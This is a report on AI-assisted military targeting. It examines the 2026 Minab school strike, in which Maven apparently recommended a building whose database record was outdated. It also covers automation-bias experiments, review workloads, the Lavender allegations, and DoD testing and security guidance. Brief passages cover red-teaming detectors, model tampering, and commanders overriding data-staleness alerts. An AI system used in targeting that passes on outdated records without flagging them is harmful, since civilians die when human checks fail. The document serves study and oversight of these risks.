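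It is still unclear how many missiles hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission counted two, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, Just Security described three and said the second hit a prayer room where the principal had taken the children for shelter. It also placed the calls to parents after the first impact, which conflicts with Amnesty's account.

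The sequence matters because a pause between missiles might have let someone see the first result and stop the rest. If the crew launched them all together on a fixed program, the practical chance to prevent the deaths came before launch.

### How many people died

Reported casualty totals range from 108 to 182. The early ones came mainly from Iranian officials and state media, when Iran had shut down the internet and most foreign journalists couldn't enter the country. Some of the figures appeared in English in UN News (2026), in Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, and in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which is openly hostile to the Trump administration.

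| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, on the day | At least 108 | Associated Press |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students | Ali and Stewart |
| Minab's prosecutor, final count | 156 | Crust News |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | EconoTimes |
| Airwars, from names and other public sources | 157 to 168 | Associated Press |
| UN fact-finding mission, March | More than 168 | UN News |
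| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | The New York Times |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |

The most detailed counts are similar. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all 13 or younger. The prosecutor counted 120 pupils, and his total also includes an unborn child. Both list 26 teachers or other school staff. The highest figure may be a mix-up, since the Associated Press reports that state media gave 168 as the total number of dead.

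### Where the checks failed

Just Security's analysis places the main failure in target development, where staff should have found out what the building was. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but word didn't spread far enough among military staffs and intelligence agencies. The people developing targets never learned of it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that the analyst flagged the change in a 2019 note, which went unseen because the systems involved didn't exchange data.

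This is a good argument for the shared-data networks that the Pentagon is building, where a single correction would have reached every application. But the analyst also needed the authority to change the label, or at least to block the entry from use until someone had reviewed it. Otherwise, even with the systems connected, the note could have remained a comment that nobody had to read.

Vetting should have caught the error next. The Times reports that intelligence officers are expected to check old DIA data against newer images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A sports field beside brightly painted walls is fairly easy to see. If the Joint Chiefs' five-year rule for reviewing target folders still applied and covered this building, it required two reviews between early 2016 and the strike. Nobody has said publicly whether they took place.

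Senior commanders also bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of Cohen's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The alerts were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays CNN's earlier report. By approving the strikes, the commanders skipped the renewed vetting and validation that American doctrine requires when the evidence for a target has expired.

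How bad that decision was depends partly on how many targets carried an alert. Suppose 100 of 1,000 targets did, and an analyst needs half an hour to compare one with recent images. Ten analysts would finish in five hours. With 600 alerts they would need 30 hours, and officers might have started ignoring the warnings, like the staff in GAO's audit whose intrusion alarm was always red. But even 30 hours is not long, and buildings can't move. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so they could have done this work beforehand.

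Legal review was unlikely to help because the lawyers would have worked from the same wrong label. Just Security argues that the failure was therefore systemic rather than one person's.

The no-strike list should have protected the school even with a wrong entry in the target database, but it was also out of date. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that this was well known there. His office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, had been updating such lists until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists didn't assess the Minab site before the strike, and it linked this to the cuts.

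A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The cuts may well explain why fewer people were left to find the original error, but they can't explain the error itself, which had gone uncorrected for about a decade under three presidents.

Staff apparently measured the coordinates accurately. The missiles hit the building that the coordinates described, so a more precise measurement would have changed nothing. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the UN mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had gone astray. That finding is consistent with a deliberate attack on children, but also with the database error, which led staff to aim at a building they took to be part of the base.

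### AI's part in the strike

AI software probably helped put the school on the target list, but it didn't create the error in the record. Nobody has published logs that would show how much its recommendation influenced the commanders.

In March, officials told the Times that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame for the strike. The officials said this was unlikely and that they suspected ordinary human error. The Times added that Claude, the language model then in use with Maven, helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets. Former military officials and others familiar with the operation gave Semafor a similar account, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026).

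Bloomberg's later reporting describes a larger role for AI. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labeled the site as a Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among its recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. EconoTimes, which relays this account, notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished findings attribute the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI.

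The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the officials in March were discussing where the error began and Bloomberg's sources were describing what happened to it afterward. Trusting a recommendation too much is also a human error. Both groups could also have had reasons to shift blame, since an officer who approved a bad target might prefer to fault the software and an official who promotes it might prefer to fault the officer.

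Other statements add little about this building. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets throughout the campaign, so its involvement at Minab is plausible but unproven. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, but this was his own assessment. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI systems in the war largely did what their programmers intended. Even if this was true at Minab, it would not rule out an error, because a program that ranks sites from a database will rank outdated entries along with the rest.

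No published account names a cyber attack as a cause of the strike.

### How a model passes on an old error

If Bloomberg's account is right, it fits Just Security's warning that AI could "launder" an old mistake. A model reads an entry that describes a naval building, finds that the neighboring buildings really are naval, and ranks it highly because the navy is a priority. The recommendation is dated during the war but relies on evidence from before 2016. Checking it against the database wouldn't reveal the error, because the model got its information from that database.

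If 2 percent of the entries in a target database describe buildings that have since passed to civilians, a list of 1,000 targets drawn evenly from the whole database will contain about 20 such buildings, however well the model ranks them. Somebody has to compare the entries with newer evidence to remove those 20.

AI could do some of that comparison. A vision model trained to recognize playgrounds could have marked the painted sports field, and a language model searching the web could have found the school's website. But a program built to find military targets won't search for evidence that a target is a school unless someone asks for it. The warnings at Minab also suggest that more alerts are of little use when commanders can dismiss them.

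The checks before the strike missed a ten-year-old error, so they would probably also miss a record carefully forged by an intruder. An outdated entry is easy to detect because its age is recorded, and here the system flagged the age of its data. An intruder would try to make an altered record look current, so no such alert would appear.

### The embassy in Belgrade

American forces had made a similar mistake long before they used AI. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

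George Tenet, the CIA's director, described the causes to Congress that July. Staff knew the arms agency's street address but worked out its position from the numbering on other streets, which led them to the wrong building. The embassy had moved in 1996, and none of the databases used to check targets had its correct location. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and said so before the attack, but it went ahead. Tenet said that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin", a remark the Times quoted in its report on Minab.

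In Belgrade, the CIA chose a real military target but gave the wrong location for it. At Minab, the location was right but the description was out of date. Measuring the coordinates again from the correct address would have saved only the embassy, while a current record of what stood at the coordinates would have saved both buildings.

However, the organizations failed in much the same way. Military planners in 1999 assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and Central Command in 2026 apparently relied on DIA in the same way. In both cases, the data meant to protect civilian sites was also wrong, and somebody who knew or suspected the truth couldn't get it to the people who could stop the strike. These failures didn't require AI, but AI lets a military use many more old records in a day, so the same weakness can produce more wrong targets.

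### The unpublished investigation

Central Command knew within a week that it had probably hit the school. The first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit, indicated that the United States was responsible, Cohen reports. In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with everyone from planners to the crews who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings in April.

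Central Command then held on to them. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, called the inquiry "complex" and promised to publish the findings when it was done, Crust News reports. He also said it had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They suspected leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassing report like DIA's 2025 assessment of the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

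Because of the secrecy, only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed. Commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the findings to avoid repeating the mistake.

President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In the summer he said "I don't think it was us", and he later said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. Past administrations explained such errors sooner. Tenet testified publicly 11 weeks after the Belgrade bombing, and the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike in less than a month.

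Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the findings. Six Democratic senators demanded an explanation in March, and about two dozen wrote to Hegseth and Cooper in the summer asking for an unclassified account of what went wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a repeat. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that he also expected a full report. In September, Representative Thomas Massie, another Republican, filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth, in which he notes that the strike followed Hegseth's move to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements.

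On October 13, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to provide, by October 26, the investigation's status and a release date for its report. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November 3 elections. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. In mid-November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) assessed the strike's legality in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, using the evidence available to outsiders.

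### Legal assessments

Few published legal analyses treat a mistake as a complete defense. Lawfare argues that the United States could still have broken the law of war if its forces neglected precautions such as keeping no-strike lists current. Just Security finds the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets, because public satellite images showed the building's new use.

Whether anyone committed a war crime is harder to settle and depends on intent. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to show that someone meant to attack a civilian object. Just Security wrote in March that an outdated database entry fell well short of this. It called dereliction of duty a more realistic charge under American military law, since prosecutors would only have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of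 it, and neglected it.

CNN's later reporting strengthens the case for that charge. Just Security had written that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' acts unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassified building. Commanders reportedly received alerts that intelligence was old, not that a target was a school. Ignoring such an alert looks more like recklessness or negligence than intent.

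The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion on September 17. Anzalone reports that it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack". EconoTimes quotes the mission as naming a different offense, "making a civilian object the object of an attack". According to Crust News, the mission also found that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it didn't consider the report credible. Shalev reports that the mission had written to Washington three times without an answer.

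The UN fact-finding mission reasoned that the attack was indiscriminate because of a reckless failure to verify the target, according to Rona's (2026) summary in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*. "Indiscriminate" is an odd word for missiles that hit the building they were aimed at. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

The introduction to Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, raises the question of why Iran would put a school next to a military base. The law requires governments to keep civilians away from military sites where feasible. But an attacker must still check its targets even if the government fails to do this, and experts told the Washington Post that the school's location didn't make it a legitimate target.

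## Can people check AI output as fast as it arrives?

A military can review a thousand AI-derived targets in a day if it assigns a few dozen qualified people. Whether they would catch the errors is less certain. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how people treat a machine's advice, and none of those described here tested staff over a long shift of reviewing real targets.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

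Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It causes errors of commission, such as firing because the screen wrongly shows a threat, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a tank because the software drew no box around it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

Overtrust contributed to two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot air defense crews shot down the British Tornado described earlier and, days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures, including errors in the Patriot's automatic tracking and identification and a habit of defaulting to the automated settings. British investigators found that the crew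 that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Telling crews to trust their machines less, which might have saved the Tornado, would not have prevented this error.

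### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers told participants that the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either been extensively tested or was still being tested.

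Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20 percent for people with the least, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more understand its limits.

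However, changing an answer could be reasonable, since the advice was often right. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser who might do better than they could, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the untimed practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group.

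The cadets were also better at the task than the public, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent, so they needed advice less. But a gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted switching rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets also switched almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still being tested (8.5 and 4.6 percent), while the public hardly distinguished between them. This suggests that trained users pay attention to a model's test record if they are told about it.

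Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The percentages for cadets seem to include rounds where the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the cadet had nothing to change. They are based on 516 rounds, and only about 524 should have included any AI advice (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions). The researchers also caution that keeping an answer may reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

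This experiment resembles targeting more closely than the other American ones do, because future officers identified military objects under time pressure. But they answered one clear question at a time, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They also gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box first. People are less likely to change an answer once they have committed to it, so the experiment may understate automation bias in practice. It also didn't measure errors of omission.

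### When the advice can't be checked

People deferred far more in an experiment that gave them no way to verify the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 participants a series of eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

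The robot disagreed with participants at random in half of the trials. When it did, they reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. They were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones, so they weren't following it blindly. But they couldn't look at the evidence again, and nobody had told them that the robot's answers were random.

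Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't intend the task to model real military identification, but it does resemble a real situation in which an officer reads an AI summary without access to the reports behind it. The contrast with the West Point result suggests that access to the evidence may matter more than a general attitude to AI, although the participants and tasks also differed in other ways.

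Time pressure also makes people rely more on AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a test in which 28 people judged pathology images with AI advice. Their reliance on the advice, measured by how far they moved their own estimates toward the AI's, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. The increase is modest and the task was medical, but targeting staff also analyze images in a hurry, and they may be under more pressure for longer.

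Errors can be harder to catch when a model makes fewer of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has agreed with the last 200 labels has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

### The experiment with Israeli personnel

The most realistic study of targeting decisions suggests that military personnel distrust algorithmic advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments with a replica of a real military targeting aid. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the experiments involved a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral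 damage.

Yahli Shereshevsky (2026), a law lecturer and one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. Giving them more detailed information closed the gap. He found no evidence of automation bias, but he calls this a single study with clear limitations.

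The study used military personnel, strike decisions and a realistic screen, so it resembles targeting more closely than the aircraft task does. But it compares trust in a machine with trust in a person, and participants could approve fewer AI-derived strikes than human-derived ones while still approving too many of both. A survey also can't easily reproduce the fatigue of checking the hundredth target of a night shift, or the pressure of a commander waiting for the list.

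In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, no participant with a robot adviser described following its advice blindly. This is weak evidence that they didn't, because people may not notice their own automation bias.

### A thousand targets in a day

Reviewing 1,000 targets at 20 minutes each takes about 333 analyst-hours, which would occupy 42 people for an eight-hour shift. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in about 5.6 hours.

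US Central Command counted more than 1,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to Defense One. The total reached 1,700 in 72 hours (Phillips, 2026, *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*), about 6,000 in 13 days (CENTCOM, 2026, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*), more than 11,000 in 29 days (CENTCOM, 2026, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days*) and more than 13,000 by April 6 (CENTCOM, 2026, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*). Dividing the increase between totals by the number of days between them gives an approximate daily rate.

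| Days of the war | New targets struck | Average per day | Analyst-hours per day at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 2–3 | 700 | 350 | 117 |
| 4–13 | 4,300 | 430 | 143 |
| 14–29 | 5,000 | 313 | 104 |
| 30–38 | 2,000 | 222 | 74 |

After the first day, the busiest period would have needed about 18 analysts a day. Even with two independent reviewers for every target, the first day would have needed 84 analysts. More than 100,000 people use Maven, so a staff shortage is not a convincing reason for a 20-second check, although far fewer of them are qualified to judge a target.

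AI didn't necessarily propose all of these targets. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) says the military used AI to combine intelligence, help prioritize targets and assemble strike packages. The totals also leave out later fighting. According to LaPorta's *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*, the Pentagon says the named operation ended on May 5. But the war was still going on in November, when Slayton (2026) wrote *CENTCOM launches a podcast as the war with Iran continues*.

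Reviewers also have to examine the targets they reject. If software proposed 5,000 candidates a day, the volume that Maven can reportedly process, reviewing each for 20 minutes would take 1,667 hours, or about 208 people working eight-hour shifts. The 20 minutes covers only the evidence already in the folder. Waiting for a new drone pass, or for an agency to answer a question, takes much longer.

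Much of the checking can happen before a war. Gen. Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the opening strikes followed "months and in some cases years" of planning and refinement of the targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Spread over 100 days, 1,000 reviews of 20 minutes each take a little over three hours a day. But an early review goes out of date, and at Minab commanders bypassed warnings that this had happened.

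Targets also arrive unevenly. Suppose about 42 arrive each hour and 14 analysts can each review three an hour, so they just keep up. If 100 arrive in a single hour, 58 will be left over, and the backlog will never shrink because the analysts have no spare time. With 20 analysts, 40 would be left over, and the backlog would clear in a little over two hours. If a headquarters plans for the average load, its staff will have to rush whenever the fighting intensifies, which is when they most need to be careful.

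### The staff Maven saves

The Army's comparison of about 20 Maven users with a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff also matters for review time. Kahn and colleagues relay a related claim that the 18th Airborne Corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100.

If 20 people spent an eight-hour shift only reviewing 1,000 targets, each target would get 9.6 minutes of staff time. With 2,000 people, each target would get 16 hours. This comparison is unfair to Maven because many of the 2,000 were moving data between systems, not judging targets. Some of them would still have noticed odd reports.

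The saving in staff therefore makes a thorough check possible but does not guarantee one. If the Army kept 60 of the 2,000 people as reviewers alongside the 20 operators, it would still eliminate about 96 percent of the jobs and have nearly half an hour of reviewer time for each of 1,000 targets. The claim that AI frees people for judgment would be more credible if the Army published how many of them it had moved to checking.

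### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known allegation that approval became a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly identified suspected militants in Gaza. The news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported it in the first week of April 2024 (Sharma, 2024, *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*). The reporter, Yuval Abraham, had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Responsible Statecraft, Lavender gave each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and at its peak had marked about 37,000 people.

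Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* quotes an officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing except a "stamp of approval". It also quotes a colleague who trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. According to Abraham's sources, the main check was whether the target was a man, which would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian such as a teacher.

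The sources also said that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found about 90 percent correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. Nobody outside has examined the sample, and the result depends on how the staff defined a militant. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 minutes each would take about 12,300 hours. Fifty analysts working eight hours a day could do that in about a month.

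The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also call the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They cite later Washington Post reporting to argue that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. The public evidence can't settle the dispute because it consists of anonymous testimony and official statements that contradict it.

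If Kahn and colleagues are right, longer reviews might have changed little, because a careful analyst will still approve a target that meets a low standard. The same applies to rules on how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The NZ Herald, citing a former military lawyer and an Israeli human rights group, reports that the accepted number rose from one for a senior militant in 2014 to about 15 for a junior militant in the Gaza war. The Israeli military says its assessments follow the law of war.

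The Israeli military has said it aims for a "complete match" between a human analyst's recommendation and that of another system, Habsora, which proposes locations to strike, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. This would be a strong safeguard if the analyst reached a conclusion before seeing the software's, but otherwise a match may only show that the analyst agreed to the software's recommendation.

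### The dispute in Congress

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on military AI warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members that can't pass bills, held the hearing on September 16, 2026. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, a Carnegie Endowment researcher and the military ethicist Joe Chapa.

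Critics are concerned more with the pace of AI-assisted targeting than with the machines. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that people have less chance to deliberate when software produces recommendations faster than they can question them, or when commanders measure success by the number of targets, and that human judgment then becomes a procedure. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that militaries are bringing AI into decisions about how much civilian harm to expect, as well as whom to attack.

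The hearing notice treated neither the benefits nor the harms of AI as settled, and the clearer case for AI came from outside the hearing. Its defenders say that software can do the searching and sorting, which gives people more time to judge, and that people die when decisions are slow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, recalls planners telling him in 2015 that it could take over 45 days to get a target in Syria approved. Another question in the article is how many people died because American forces didn't strike Islamic State fighters sooner. The article also describes a Palantir demonstration of software that looks for civilians in or near a proposed target, though a sales demonstration isn't evidence of how the software performs in war.

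The 45-day example supports faster approval but gives little reason to shorten the 20-minute check, which is only about 0.03 percent of that time. Nearly all of the delay must have been spent waiting for people, meetings or signatures, and AI could eliminate much of that waiting without shortening the check. The defenders' argument is strongest when a launcher is about to fire, because even 20 minutes may be too long.

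Some writers on military AI think both camps expect too much of the final approval. A one-minute review can stop an obvious mistake but can't make up for a bad database. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors, because time is short and information incomplete. The legal article *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* similarly argues that militaries must take precautions at every stage, including some that don't depend on the operator.

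Better checking wouldn't answer Shereshevsky's objection that AI could lead to far more destruction even if every target were correct and lawful. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find more targets. In his example, people identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. He suggests stricter limits on civilian harm in AI-assisted strikes, but accepts that his argument is theoretical and that armies might cause as much destruction without AI.

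### Which remedies would help?

The most obvious way to ration time is to review risky targets for longer. A headquarters could spend an hour on each of 200 difficult targets and 10 minutes on each of 800 simpler ones, using the same 333 hours as before. But a school recorded as a barracks would probably be sorted with the simple targets, so reviewers should also fully check a random sample of those. If 2 percent of the simple targets were wrong, a perfect check of 50 would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). This could warn staff that their sorting was unsafe, though it wouldn't protect every wrongly listed building.

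Software could also show the evidence against striking a target, such as a playground in a recent image. But experiments on civilian tasks suggest that explanations alone help little. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), machine-written analysis didn't significantly change people's accuracy or reliance on AI when they predicted incomes and repeat offenses. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations changed how much people relied on AI but not their overall accuracy. People best distinguished correct from incorrect predictions when they saw no explanation.

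The extra detail in the Israeli experiment made participants more willing to accept the software's targets, which is an improvement only if the targets are right. None of these studies tested a screen that shows evidence against the software's recommendation. Such evidence seems more promising than a fluent justification because it gives the reviewer something to check, but it is useful only if someone has collected it.

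Seeding known errors means adding false targets to the queue to see whether reviewers reject them. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Adding 20 false targets to 1,000 would take reviewers less than seven extra hours at 20 minutes each. If they caught 15 of the 20, their estimated detection rate would be 75 percent, though with so few seeds the true rate could be from about 51 to 91 percent. Commanders would still learn whether a 20-second review caught any of the false targets.

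The seeds have to resemble real errors, or reviewers will learn to recognize them. The software should also remove every seed automatically before a list goes to strike planners, whatever the reviewer decided. NORAD's false alarm in 1979 began when test data entered a live warning system, and a fake target that left the review queue by mistake could be worse.

Forced delays take little staff time, because a hundred targets can wait at once, but they don't ensure that anyone checks the targets. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people took longer over decisions with higher stakes yet tended to defer more often to an AI that was wrong. The task was artificial and the result only a trend, but it gives little reason to expect an on-screen countdown alone to help. A delay also gives a moving target time to get away.

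It might work better to require analysts to do something specific during the delay, such as writing down what the object is before the software reveals its label. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several on people reviewing AI-written plans and found few significant differences in how often they missed errors. Office workers checking plans differ from analysts checking targets, but the result is a reason not to assume that adding a required step will make people think.

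## How are AI targeting systems tested and approved for use?

No single American office approves AI targeting systems. Testers judge whether a system works, an "authorizing official" decides whether its security risks are acceptable, and commanders decide what their staff may use it for. Each of them judges the system as it is at the time, so their conclusions may be out of date once it is retrained or patched, or used against a different enemy.

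### From test images to field use

Suppose a contractor builds a detector that finds vehicles in drone video. The first test uses images that the developers kept out of training. A drone films about 30 frames a second, so neighboring frames look nearly the same. If some frames from a flight go into training and others into the test, the detector can score well because it has trained on nearly identical frames. Testers avoid this by keeping whole flights, and preferably whole regions, out of training.

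The Department of Defense calls this early stage developmental testing and covers it in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) presents the guidebook's topics, which include test data, artificial data and "model visibility", or how much of a model testers can see. Artificial images can fill gaps, but a detector may learn quirks of the software that made them, so testers still need some real images.

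Red teams then attack the detector and the computers around it, using the methods described earlier. Testers learn most by doing this twice, once with access to the model's weights and once without, because an enemy may or may not have a copy of them.

Trials with operators measure how an AI detector affects people's decisions, which the detector's own score does not show. A detector that finds 90 percent of vehicles may help a rested analyst but mislead a tired one. In a useful trial, some crews work with the AI and others without it on the same scenes, and testers count the wrong targets each group approves.

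After the authorizing official accepts the security risks, the system goes into use and monitoring begins. In the field, there are no verified labels to compare with the model's, but staff can track how often analysts reject a label and investigate if the rate jumps from 5 to 20 percent in a week. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the model is accurate or that analysts have stopped checking its labels. To find out which, someone has to check a random sample of accepted labels against better evidence.

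In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental testers, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) argue that the Defense Department should treat AI testing as a process that starts with the system's design, rather than as a single event.

### The 2025 AI cybersecurity guide

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) is the most detailed public account of how the department wants AI secured. It is guidance, and each part of the department chooses the measures that suit its systems. But every system still needs a security assessment and an authorization, and under the guide, tailoring the measures doesn't allow anyone to skip steps.

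The guide asks teams to:

- record where training data came from and how reliable it is
- write a data security plan before buying anything, and update it as the use of the system changes
- hold suppliers to the same security standards as the organization that will use the system
- check models and data for tampering, and list the software components inside them
- test the AI under realistic, contested conditions.

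For approval, a team first assesses the model, then adds the evidence to the security file for the servers or cloud that will run it. If a scan of those computers finds a serious flaw, administrators fix it and the AI team retests the model, because a patch can change the model's output even if its weights stay the same. For example, a new version of an image library may shrink each frame slightly differently, which changes the pixels that the detector receives.

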